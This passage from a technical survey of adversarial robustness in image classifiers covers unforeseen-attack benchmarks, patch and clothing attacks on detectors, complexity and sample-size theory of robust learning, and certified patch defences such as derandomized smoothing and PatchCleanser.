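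An attacker can also combine two attacks by splitting the allowed change between them, for example by rotating an image by up to 15 degrees instead of 30 and changing each pixel by up to 2/255 instead of 4/255. A CIFAR-10 network kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose between rotation and pixel changes, but only 56.0% when the attacker could combine them. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. A list of attack sets therefore leaves out the combinations unless the defender adds them.

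### Attacks held back for testing

Since no list is complete, a more realistic test uses attacks that the defender didn't train on. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark for this, ImageNet-UA, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Its six attacks are L1 changes, warping, changes to the compressed JPEG form of the image, and computed versions of fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture). In the snow attack, the program adjusts the direction and brightness of the flakes to raise the loss for the true label or lower it for a chosen wrong one.

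Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark compares each network with networks trained on the attack in question. For one attack, the score is

100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six attack sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)

The final score is the average over the six attacks. A score of 50 means the network is roughly half as accurate under these attacks as networks trained against each one.

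An ordinary network scored 14.0. L∞ training helped at first, but larger training budgets eventually made the network worse against the unfamiliar attacks:

| L∞ budget in training | Score under L∞ attack | Score on the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The network trained at 4/255 does better on the held-out attacks than the one trained at 16/255 and is more accurate on unaltered images (83.9% compared with 74.5%), but someone who tested only with L∞ attacks would choose the one trained at 16/255.

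Among the single attacks, training on L2 gave the highest score, 50.7. Training on L2 and L∞ together took twice the computation and gave a score of 50.9. Kang and colleagues also tried methods without adversarial training. AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each training image, raised the score of an ordinary network from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered images. Training on about a billion images raised another network's score from 13.4 to 19.0.

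The attackers in these tests had to make the classifier output one randomly chosen wrong label. That is harder than causing any wrong label, so the accuracies behind the scores would probably be lower against an attacker who could aim for any wrong label. The benchmark also has no patch attack. Its snow attack is the closest, since it covers many small regions of the image, but the attacker can't freely choose what appears in them.

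### Training against a perceptual distance

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to cover unforeseen attacks with one broad attack set that contains every change too small for a person to notice. Nobody can compute what people notice exactly, so they used an approximation called LPIPS. To compare two images, a program feeds both through a neural network and records the values in its inner layers, which it rescales and joins into one long list φ for each image. The distance is

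d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Shifting an image by one pixel changes many pixel values but few of the patterns that the inner layers respond to, so the LPIPS distance stays small.

To check the approximation, the researchers showed people an original and an attacked image for one second each and asked whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on seven kinds of attack. The LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet, an older image classifier, correlated at 0.94 with how often people saw a difference.

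Training uses the usual objective, with all images within a distance ε as the attack set. The set has a complicated shape, which makes projection difficult, so the inner search subtracts a penalty for leaving it:

loss − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the set and grows in proportion to distance from it. The loss here is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the true label.

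The network trained this way on ImageNet-100 had not been trained on any of the five attacks, but it withstood all five on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for the L2 network. On CIFAR-10, the best version kept 27.8% accuracy under four attacks, while worst-loss training on the same four reached 21.4% and took four times as long.

This broader robustness came with lower accuracy on unaltered images, which was 72.6% on ImageNet-100, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training. The network was also less accurate under each attack than a network trained on that attack alone, with 45.0% instead of 55.7% under L∞, 51.3% instead of 65.3% under warping and 45.1% instead of 69.3% under recolouring. Although the training carries over well to several familiar attacks, it falls far short of securing the LPIPS set it was meant to cover, since the strongest attack that Laidlaw and colleagues designed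 for that set reduced the network's accuracy to 2.4%.

Patches lie outside that set in any case. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a patch may be plainly visible without changing what the image shows, and they did not test any patch attacks.

### Patches combined with faint changes

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, to resist both patches and adversarial clothing. Such clothing has a computed pattern that covers most of the wearer and hides them from the detector. Training on very large patches failed, probably because they destroy too much of the object, so the researchers combined small patches with changes of up to 4/255 across the whole image.

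For each batch of images, the program repeats these steps eight times:

1. Run the detector on the changed images. In a single backward pass, compute the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels.
2. Update the weights.
3. Move the faint change and the patch content in the direction that raises the loss. Clip them to ±4/255 and ±64/255.
4. Choose a random square near the centre of each object's box. If the box is square, the side of the patch is 40% of the side of the box.
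5. Divide the patch into 8 × 8 = 64 cells and keep the 32 where the gradient is largest on average.
6. Add the patch content in those cells, and the faint change everywhere, to the original images.

Each box has a 50% chance of getting a patch, which helps the detector stay accurate on objects without patches. The patch's position is random because the detector could otherwise learn to infer the box from the patch.

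Most of the time saved comes from step 1, which uses one pass for both the attack and the training. The search by Wu and colleagues would need 5 × (10 + 30) = 200 passes per weight update for an image with five objects, with ten trial positions and 30 PGD steps per object. PBCAT needs one pass, regardless of the number of objects. Training Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 34 hours for training with faint changes alone. These times exclude the adversarial training on ImageNet, which supplied the starting weights and which Li and colleagues consider necessary.

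They then attacked the finished detectors directly, with full access to the gradients. The scores are average precision out of 100 for detecting people:

| Defence | Patch | Clothing with a repeating pattern | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Jedi, which finds and removes patches | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training on faint changes | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

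PBCAT scored 95.4 on unaltered photographs, compared with 96.2 without a defence. The comparison included ten defences without adversarial training, one of which was Jedi, and none of the ten scored above 6 against either kind of clothing.

The gains depend on combining all the parts. Training on square patches alone scored 35.4 against patches, slightly less than no defence, and below 2 against clothing. Adding the faint changes raised the patch score to 72.8, but the clothing scores were 24.9 and 19.5, lower than with faint changes alone. Only choosing the cells by gradient raised them above that level. Keeping 70% of the cells instead of half reduced the score against the repeating pattern to 19.0. Li and colleagues report these comparisons on the same three attacks as the main results, so although the attacks were absent from training, they may have influenced the choice of settings.

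The method also leaves different weaknesses in different detectors. FCOS, which finds objects in a single stage, scored 55.1 against the repeating pattern but 26.0 against camouflage. DN-DETR, which uses a transformer, scored 16.8 against the repeating pattern and 56.8 against camouflage. Against patches, FCOS improved only from 53.9 to 58.0.

There is little evidence from physical tests. Li and colleagues ran the detector on four videos of people in adversarial clothing and report that it found the people in most frames, but they give no scores. The videos came from the researchers who had designed the clothing, so nobody had optimized the patterns to fool the new detector.

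### When one patch becomes several

An 8 × 8 patch can go in 625 positions in a 32 × 32 image. Two such patches have 195,000 possible pairs of positions, and four have more than six billion combinations, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. Training on one patch can still help against several. Wu and colleagues trained only on single rectangles, and their networks still resisted the group of stickers on the stop sign. However, those stickers were in fixed places, and an attacker who could move them might do better.

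Other researchers have tried to repair the image before classifying it. Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, put black and white stickers on six real road signs, using the method of Eykholt and colleagues, and took 90 photographs with different sticker layouts. The stickers fooled the classifier in all 90. How many signs the defence recovered depended on what the defender knew:

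| What the defender knows | Repair | Signs recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Where the stickers are | Turn light pixels black and dark ones white | 92% |
| Where the stickers are | Fill in the area from its surroundings | 68% |
| Only the attack method | Fill in the three likeliest sticker layouts | 70% |
| Nothing | Fill in random blocks, 100 times, and add up the outputs | 41% |

The 92% figure depends on the stickers being black and white and on the defender knowing where they are. With filling in, a defender who could only guess the layout did as well as one who knew it. The result for a defender who knows nothing is probably too high, because the researchers chose the size and number of blocks that worked best on these photographs. They also computed the stickers against the classifier without its defence, so the test was not adaptive.

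*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) tested a defence against up to four patches on ImageNet photographs. The defence smooths out pixels that differ sharply from their neighbours, then has a vision transformer classify many partial views of the image and takes a vote. Its robust accuracy was 53.2% with one patch covering 1% of the image and 46.3% with four such patches. An earlier defence that uses the voting without the smoothing fell from 43.8% to 31.2%.

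These figures are hard to interpret. The reported accuracy on clean images also falls, from 85.1% to 79.8%, as the number of patches rises, even though clean images contain no patches. All the patches were in the corners, but placing a patch better can make an attack on a vision transformer far stronger. Khanal and colleagues report no attack computed through the filter, so a patch designed to survive the smoothing could do considerably more damage.

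## Why a robust classifier is hard to find

Even the most robust networks still mislabel many attacked images, whether the attack is a faint change or a patch. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible explanations for such failures:

- No robust classifier exists.
- A robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too much training data.
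- The data would be enough, but the computation takes too long.
- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

People seem to classify images robustly and with few errors, which is evidence that a robust classifier exists. Most of the theory on why one is hard to find concerns data and computation.

### A formula with two players

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared the computational difficulty of attacking a network with that of making it robust. A small logical formula shows the difference. Let w, u and v each be true or false, and let

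R = (w or u) and (not w or v) and (not w or not v)

The defender chooses w, which stands for a weight. The attacker then chooses u and v, which stand for pixels, and wins if R is true.

| | u false, v false | u false, v true | u true, v false | u true, v true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w false | R false | R false | R true | R true |
| w true | R false | R false | R false | R false |

If w is false, R is true whenever u is true, so the attacker wins. If w is true, R requires v to be both true and false, so the attacker can't win.

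For a given w, the attacker asks whether any values of u and v make R true. When w is false, the answer is yes, because R is true when u is true and v is false. This example is a short proof that anyone can check quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof of this kind, although finding the proof may take a very long time. The hardest questions in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every question in NP.

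The defender asks whether there is a w that makes R false for all u and v. The answer is again yes, but naming the right w doesn't prove it, because a checker still has to rule out every choice the attacker could make. The attacker has four choices here and would have about 10³⁰ with 100 true-or-false pixels. Questions of the form "there is a choice such that, for all replies, …" make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest questions on the second level would stay hard even for a machine that could answer any NP question in one step.

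### From the formula to a network

Marro and Lombardi's theorems concern ReLU networks, which combine sums and multiplication by constants with the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). They proved two results:

- Deciding whether some change within a budget ε alters the network's label for an image is NP-complete.
- Deciding whether there are acceptable weights for which no such change alters the label is complete for the second level, even for a single image.

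The proof builds a network that computes a formula. It starts from an image whose pixels are all 0.5 and sets the budget to 0.5, so the attacker can give any pixel any value from 0 to 1. The network treats a pixel above 0.5 as true and any other pixel as false. It can make this sharp distinction because pixel values in an image file come in steps. If μ is the smallest step, then

step(z) = ( ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − μ) ) / μ

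is 0 when z is zero or negative and 1 when z is μ or more. Similar expressions give "and", "or" and "not". The network gives the original grey image label 0, and gives any other image label 1 exactly when the formula is true.

A successful attack on this network therefore makes the formula true, and deciding whether the formula can be made true is an NP-complete problem. For the training result, some of the formula's variables become weights, like w in the example. A fast method for finding robust weights would then be a fast way to determine whether any given "there is … for all …" formula of this type is true.

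The theorem needs a condition on which weights are acceptable. Without one, the defender could usually set the last layer's weights to zero, which gives a classifier that always outputs the same label. Such a classifier is perfectly robust and useless. In practice the condition might be a minimum clean accuracy, but in the proof it only requires each adjustable weight to be 0 or 1. (The printed theorem says that *if* the weights are acceptable, then they are robust, which any unacceptable weights would satisfy. The proof asks for weights that are acceptable *and* robust.)

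### What the theorem means for training

These are worst-case results. If the hierarchy conjecture holds, no fast method can find robust weights for every ReLU network, but there may be fast methods for the networks and photographs that people use in practice. The networks in the proof were built to encode formulas, and nobody knows whether ordinary training ever encounters anything similar. Training robust networks isn't hopeless in general, since adversarial training has made CIFAR-10 networks much more robust.

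Marro and Lombardi suggest that the theorem may help explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. They point out that formulas with "there is … for all …" are much harder to solve in practice than formulas with only "there is". This makes the explanation plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

Attacking a classifier is NP-complete in the worst case, but in their own experiments on small networks, with about 2,000 to 80,000 weights, fast attacks came close to the best possible result. They compared seven such attacks with an exact solver that finds the smallest change that alters the label. On average, the attacks needed changes only 4.1% larger than the minimum on MNIST and 2.2% larger on CIFAR-10. These averages leave out the 12% and 16% of examples, respectively, for which the solver could not confirm the minimum, and those may be the hardest ones.

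The theorem also concerns norm-bounded changes. Extending it to patches looks straightforward, though Marro and Lombardi don't prove the extension. In their construction, the attacker can already set every pixel freely, as inside a patch. If we enlarge the image with pixels that the network ignores, the attacker controls only a patch of it, and the rest of the argument stays the same.

The closest proved result for patches is about the attacker's problem. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) asks whether, for a fixed network and a fixed region of the image, some content for that region makes the network output a chosen label whatever the remaining pixels show. If the patch's values come from a finite list, as in an image file, this question is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. In the worst case, a perfect universal patch is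 therefore harder to find than an attack on one image. The makers of the toaster sticker had an easier task, because their patch only had to work on most photographs.

### Checking each image as it arrives

Marro and Lombardi's theorem applies to defences that rely on weights fixed in advance. They also describe a defence called Counter-Attack, which does some of its work when an image arrives. It runs an exact attack on the image and refuses to answer if any change within ε alters the label.

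Suppose an attacker changes an image x of a stop sign into an image x′ that the network labels "speed limit". If the change is within the budget ε, the check rejects x′ because it finds x, a nearby image with a different label. No attack within the budget can pass. An attacker with a larger budget needs an image that has the wrong label and also passes the check. Deciding whether such an image exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so defending is easier than attacking in the worst case.

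Counter-Attack also rejects genuine images that are within ε of an image the network labels differently. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network like the one Mądry's group tested, it would have rejected at least nine in ten test images, so it is useful only for a network that is already fairly robust. The exact attack is also slow, and a faster attack loses the guarantee because it may miss a change that alters the label.

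### Is the obstacle data or computation?

Bubeck and colleagues proved one theorem against the data explanation and one in favour of the computation explanation. The first theorem assumes that a list of candidates includes a robust classifier. The learner attacks every candidate on every training image and keeps the one that does best.

Suppose a bad candidate fails under attack on 10% of images. The chance that it makes no errors under attack on 1,000 random training images is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Even with 10⁴⁰ bad candidates on the list, the chance that any of them makes no errors is about two in a million. The number of images needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so 1,000 images can be enough to identify a robust classifier in an enormous list, although nobody could test 10⁴⁰ candidates.

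The computation theorem concerns an artificial task with two classes of points in d-dimensional space. A simple linear classifier quickly learns to separate unaltered points, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to find a robust classifier. But the number of steps needed to find one grows exponentially with d, even if the attacker can make only tiny changes.

This proof covers statistical query algorithms, which learn from averages over the data rather than from individual examples. Most standard methods, including gradient descent, work this way, but nearest-neighbour classification does not, because it compares an input with stored examples. Bubeck and colleagues believe that the task is hard for other methods too, but they could not prove it. The theorem shows that the computation required can make a robust classifier hard to find, but it is not known whether this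 is the obstacle for photographs.

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) distinguishes two ways that robust classification could require too much computation. Every robust classifier might be too slow to run, or a fast one might exist but take too long to learn. Better training could help only in the second case.

A recent result further weakens the data explanation. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case, apart from a constant factor. This holds for any attack set, so it includes patches. If some classifier of the chosen type is perfectly robust, the number of examples needed is at most proportional to

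( d + log(1/δ) ) / ε

Here ε is the share of new examples on which an attack may succeed, and δ is the chance that learning fails. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a type of classifier is. It is the largest number of inputs that classifiers of this type can label in every possible way.

One method keeps each training example with probability one half and finds the classifier that makes the fewest errors under attack on the examples it kept. It repeats this for many random selections and combines the resulting classifiers by vote. Voting matters because earlier work had shown that a single classifier can be the most robust on the training data and still fail on new data.

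The theorem covers tasks with two labels and assumes that the learner can find the most robust classifier for each selection exactly. Adversarial training only approximates this. The theorem also compares worst cases, so robustness may still require more data on a particular task. Bubeck and colleagues cite a task from Schmidt and colleagues in which ordinary learning needs one training example, while robust learning needs a number that grows with the square root of the number of input values. The theorem is therefore consistent with the gains that Bartoldson's group got from hundreds of millions of generated images.

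### When one flipped bit is too much

In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) studied inputs that are strings of zeros and ones. They proved that practically no type of classifier can be learned robustly from a reasonable number of examples if the attacker may flip a single bit.

For example, suppose the true label is either always the first bit of the input or always the second, and the learner doesn't know which. In the training data the first two bits are always equal, so both rules fit every example. When an attacker flips the first bit of an input, the two rules disagree, so whatever the classifier outputs is wrong under one of them. For at least one of the rules, the attack succeeds on at least half of all inputs, however many examples the learner has seen.

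The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The learner has to succeed for every possible distribution of the data, including awkward ones like this.
- It sees only random labelled examples and can't ask for the label of an input of its choice.
- The number of examples may grow only moderately (polynomially) with the length of the input.
- The correct answer after an attack is the true label of the changed input.

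The last assumption differs from the one in work on patches, where the correct answer is the label of the original image. Hanneke and Shaeiri also use the original label, which resolves the apparent conflict. By their definition, the input 01 in the example could be an attacked 00, which should get label 0, or an attacked 11, which should get label 1. If 00 and 11 are equally common, even the best classifier fails on half of the inputs. Their theorem guarantees only performance close to that of the best available classifier, so it doesn't help here.

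Gourdeau and colleagues also found that milder assumptions make robust learning possible. They studied rules such as "the label is 1 if bits 3, 7 and 12 are all 1", on data where flipping one bit never changes an input's probability by more than a fixed factor. A learner can succeed if the number of bits the attacker may flip grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. If that number grows faster, the learner fails, even when all inputs are equally likely. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) extends the positive result to several other types of rule.

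In their conclusion, Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that requiring a correct answer everywhere within a given distance of an input may be too demanding. Photographs are far from arbitrary data, so the theorem has few direct implications for image classifiers. It does rule out a training method guaranteed to work without assumptions about the data.

### How many dimensions a class fills

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a trained network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with a probability above 90%. To sample this set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the probability passed 90%. For an ordinary network, the resulting images still look like noise to a person.

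They then measured how many dimensions the samples spread over. The program finds perpendicular directions along which the samples vary independently, and computes the variance λ in each. The participation ratio is

(Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

With three directions of variance 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. With variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 1.44/1.02, or about 1.4, because most of the variation lies in one direction.

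For a CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The researchers argue that the network classifies exponentially more images as cats than people do, so any image is close to one that the network classifies as a cat.

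An image can have a probability above 90% for only one class, so the ten sets don't overlap. On average each can fill at most a tenth of the space of images, so the figure of 3,060 doesn't mean that "cat" fills nearly all of it. The sampling starts from noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions, and if a small change turns noise into a confident "cat", the samples keep most of that spread. The high ratio is therefore evidence that the images the network labels "cat" lie close to noise images of every kind, but it doesn't measure how much space they take up. People can also recognise drawings and noisy pictures, not only photographs.

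### Distance and dimension

Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model to connect dimension with vulnerability. They replace the set of "cats" with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that has d dimensions and lies in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max( 0, √(d/6) − R )²

where R is an average of the ellipsoid's radii. The 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1. The first term adds up these differences over the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The second term matters only if the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the other d directions.

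For D = 3,072, the first term is 509 when d is 20 but only 2 when d is 3,060. In the researchers' simulations, the total fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for ellipsoids that extend in every direction. A norm-bounded attack with a budget of 8/255 can cover a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. The toy model explains why more dimensions bring the set closer, but a squared distance of 50 is still too far for such an attack.

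Salvatore's group then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them trained to resist norm-bounded attacks. In more robust networks, the sets had fewer dimensions and lay farther from random noise. The most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, still far above the 10 for photographs. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratio was 80 for "deer" and 133 for "dog", and some samples for these classes were recognisable. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's ratio was above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, and more robust networks again had lower ratios.

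This is a correlation. Lower dimension might make a network robust, or adversarial training might produce both. Differences in confidence could also explain it. Robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% probability to the right label on photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary ones often give 95% or more. A 90% threshold is therefore much stricter for robust networks and could by itself make their sets smaller. A more direct test would be to train networks to reduce the dimension and see whether they become more robust. None of the 18 networks had been trained to do this.

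The account is also less informative about patches. A patch can change a few pixel values a lot but can't change the rest, so a "cat" image may be close by in the full space even though no patch can produce it.

### Robust classifiers and human categories

The recognisable deer and dogs would be an encouraging sign if robust networks became more like people in general. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four robust ImageNet classifiers. The team used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, with one answering "lion" and the other "race car", for instance. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

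The four classifiers matched people's choices in 48.6% to 51.3% of cases. Their average had to be near 50%, because each choice agreed with exactly one of the two classifiers being compared. The majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. A classifier that labelled pictures as people do would have matched their choices about as often, and the others would have scored lower, but none of the four came close.

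Seventeen other robust classifiers provide a fairer comparison because they were not used to create the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 did not agree with people measurably more often.

Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a classifier's answers only near the training photographs, here within 4/255 per pixel. The generated pictures lie outside that range, where the training doesn't determine which label is right. All the classifiers were trained against norm-bounded changes, so the study doesn't show how patch training would affect agreement with people. A classifier could also resist every patch on real photographs and still disagree with people about strange generated pictures, because resisting patches requires correct answers only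 on images an attacker can make with a patch.

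## Proofs that cover every patch of a given size

A defence that withstands one attack may still fail against the next. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* for two published defences that try to clean the image before classifying it. The first, local gradient smoothing, darkens pixels where the brightness changes sharply, because computed patches tend to look noisy. The second, digital watermarking, searches for a dense cluster of pixels that strongly affect the loss and blanks it out.

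Chiang's group attacked each defence twice, first ignoring the cleaning step and then taking it into account. For local gradient smoothing, they included the smoothing in the gradient calculation. Blanking has no usable gradient, so they used the workaround that Athalye and colleagues had applied to such steps. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs, where the smaller patch covers about 2% of the image:

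| Defence | Patch | Attack that ignores the defence | Attack on the whole defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | 42 × 42 | 56% | 13% |
| Digital watermarking | 60 × 60 | 45% | 5% |

The attacker was limited to the corners of the image, so these low figures would probably be even lower against an attacker who could choose any position. A proof avoids this problem because it covers every attack in the attack set, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

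### Bounds on every value in the network

Chiang and colleagues also computed the first certificates for patches, using interval bounds. The program starts with a fixed patch position. Each pixel value inside the patch could be anything from 0 to 1, and each value outside it is known exactly. The program then works out, layer by layer, the range that every value in the network could take. If the inputs of a layer have midpoints c and can vary by up to r in either direction, then its weighted sums Wx + b lie in the range

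Wc + b ± |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, the program simply applies the function to both ends of the range. At the last layer, it compares the lowest possible score of the true label with the highest possible score of every other label. If the true label still wins, no patch in that position can change the answer. For a 5 × 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image, the program repeats this for all 28 × 28 = 784 positions.

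The ranges always contain the true values, but they are often much too wide because the calculation treats related values as independent. Suppose two units both copy the same patch pixel, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0. But the calculation uses only the range of each copy, 0 to 1, so it gives the difference a range from −1 to 1. Errors like this build up from layer to layer.

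To keep the ranges narrow, Chiang's group trained their networks on the bounds themselves. Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 30.3% certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches, but only 47.8% clean accuracy. Training this network on every patch position would have taken almost 15 days, so they used a few positions per image, which took 15.4 hours. For patches of other shapes, certified accuracy was 29.0% for a line of 25 pixels and 25.1% for the worst rectangle of about the same area.

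On a set of smaller networks, the bounds were fairly tight. Their average certified accuracy was 24.9% and their accuracy under attack was 29.1%, so their worst-case accuracy must lie between these figures, which are about four points apart. The method's main weakness is that networks with such narrow bounds classify ordinary images badly. Chiang and colleagues thought it was unlikely to work on ImageNet.

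### Counting the votes a patch can change

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a simpler kind of proof. The method blanks out all but one vertical band of the image at a time. On a 32 × 32 image, the bands are 4 pixels wide and one starts at each column, wrapping around at the edge. The network classifies each band separately, and the label with the most votes is the answer.

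A patch can change only the votes of the bands it touches. If a 5 × 5 patch covers columns 10 to 14, it touches the bands that start at columns 7 to 14, which makes eight. In general, a patch of width m touches m + s − 1 bands of width s. In the worst case, all of these bands had voted for the true label and now vote for the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by two votes per band. The answer is therefore certain to stay the same if

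lead of the true label ≥ 2(m + s − 1)

with one more vote needed if a tie would go to the other label.

For the 5 × 5 patch, the true label needs a lead of 16 or 17 votes to be certified. Suppose 25 bands vote "ship" and 7 vote "aeroplane", a lead of 18. The worst possible patch flips eight votes, which changes the count to 17 against 15, and "ship" still wins. With 23 votes against 9, the worst case would be 15 against 17, so there is no certificate, although a patch that flips all eight votes may not exist. In practice a band may also vote for several labels or for none, but the same bound applies.

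Earlier smoothing methods kept a random selection of pixels and estimated the vote shares from thousands of samples. Bands work better because a patch is a compact square, which touches few bands but many random selections of pixels. They also work better because there are only 32 of them, so the program can count every vote instead of estimating the shares. When Levine and Feizi used randomly sampled bands, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 58.1% to 50.4%.

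In the final test, the method certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 5 × 5 patches, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. Both figures are far higher than those for the interval bounds. On ImageNet, with 42 × 42 patches, certified accuracy was only 13.9% and clean accuracy was 44.6%. This is probably because a narrow band shows too little of the object to distinguish among 1,000 classes.

PatchGuard, a defence from the same year, applies this kind of count inside the network. It uses a network in which each local output depends only on a small window of the image, called its receptive field. If the windows are r pixels wide and start every s pixels, a patch of width p can reach at most

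⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

windows in each direction, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For example, with windows of 17 pixels that start every 8 pixels, a 32 × 32 patch reaches at most 6 × 6 = 36 of the 676 windows in a 224 × 224 image. PatchGuard then combines the local outputs in a way that limits the influence of any 36 of them. Other groups returned to voting on bands, for example in the smoothed vision transformer, because transformers do better with partial images.

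*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that small windows reduce accuracy even without a defence. A standard 50-layer network labelled 80.1% of ImageNet images correctly, but a version with 17-pixel windows labelled only 67.3% correctly.

### Masking the image twice

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gives the network most of the image at once. It blanks out one square at a time and classifies what is left. If the square covers the whole patch, the attacker can't influence the result. The difficulty is identifying that square, because the patch's location is unknown.

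The program first needs a mask set, a collection of squares such that any patch of the assumed size lies wholly under at least one of them. For an image n pixels wide, a patch of width p and k masks in each direction, the distance s between masks and their width m are

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

For a 5 × 5 patch on a 32 × 32 image with k = 6, this gives s = ⌈28/6⌉ = 5 and m = 9. The masks start at columns 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 23, with the last one shifted left so that it ends at the edge of the image. The mask that starts at column 5, for example, hides any patch that starts at columns 5 to 9. The same six positions apply to the rows, so 6 × 6 = 36 masks of 9 × 9 pixels are enough to hide the patch at any of its 784 possible positions.

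To classify an image, the program does the following:

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the predictions agree, output that label and stop.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. For each mask that gave a different label, add every mask in the set as a second mask and classify the results. If all of these predictions agree with the label from the first mask alone, output that label and stop.
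3. If no label passes this test, output the most common label from step 1.

The second round is necessary because, for most patch positions, only one mask covers the whole patch, so the attacker may influence the other 35 predictions. Suppose a stop sign carries a sticker, and the first round gives "speed limit" 34 times, "yield" once and "stop sign" once. A majority vote would wrongly output "speed limit". The "yield" prediction comes from a mask that hides half of the sticker. When the program adds a second mask that hides all of it, the prediction changes to "stop sign", so the program rejects "yield". The "stop sign" prediction comes from the mask that hides the whole sticker. Adding a second mask doesn't change it, so the program outputs "stop sign".

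### Why the answer has to be right

The guarantee applies to an image if the network gives the unpatched version its true label y under every pair of masks, including the same mask used twice. Suppose an attacker adds any patch of the assumed size to such an image, and let R be a mask that hides the whole patch. Whenever R is applied, the network receives the same input as it would without the patch, so it predicts y.

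The program can stop in three places:

- In step 1, all the predictions agree. The prediction under R is y, so they must all be y.
- In step 2, the program outputs the label of some mask because the predictions agree under every second mask. One of those second masks is R, which gives y, so the label is y.
- In step 3, the program outputs the most common label. If that label were wrong, the prediction under R would have differed from it, and step 2 would have tested R. Every pair that includes R gives y, so R would have passed and the program would have stopped in step 2. The most common label must therefore be y.

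The proof makes no assumption about how the network works or what the patch shows, so an attacker gains nothing by knowing the defence.

To check the condition for one image, the program needs a prediction for each of the 36 masks alone and for every pair of different masks. The order of the masks doesn't matter, so there are 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs. These 666 predictions cover every possible 5 × 5 patch, of which there are more than 10¹⁸³. If any prediction is wrong, the image gets no certificate.

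### Results on ImageNet

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on ImageNet with a vision transformer. For patches covering 2% of the image, its clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the same transformer without the defence, and its certified accuracy was 62.1%. Certified accuracy was 66.4% for patches covering 1% and 59.0% for 3%. On CIFAR-10, with images enlarged to 224 × 224, certified accuracy was 89.1% for patches covering 2.4%.

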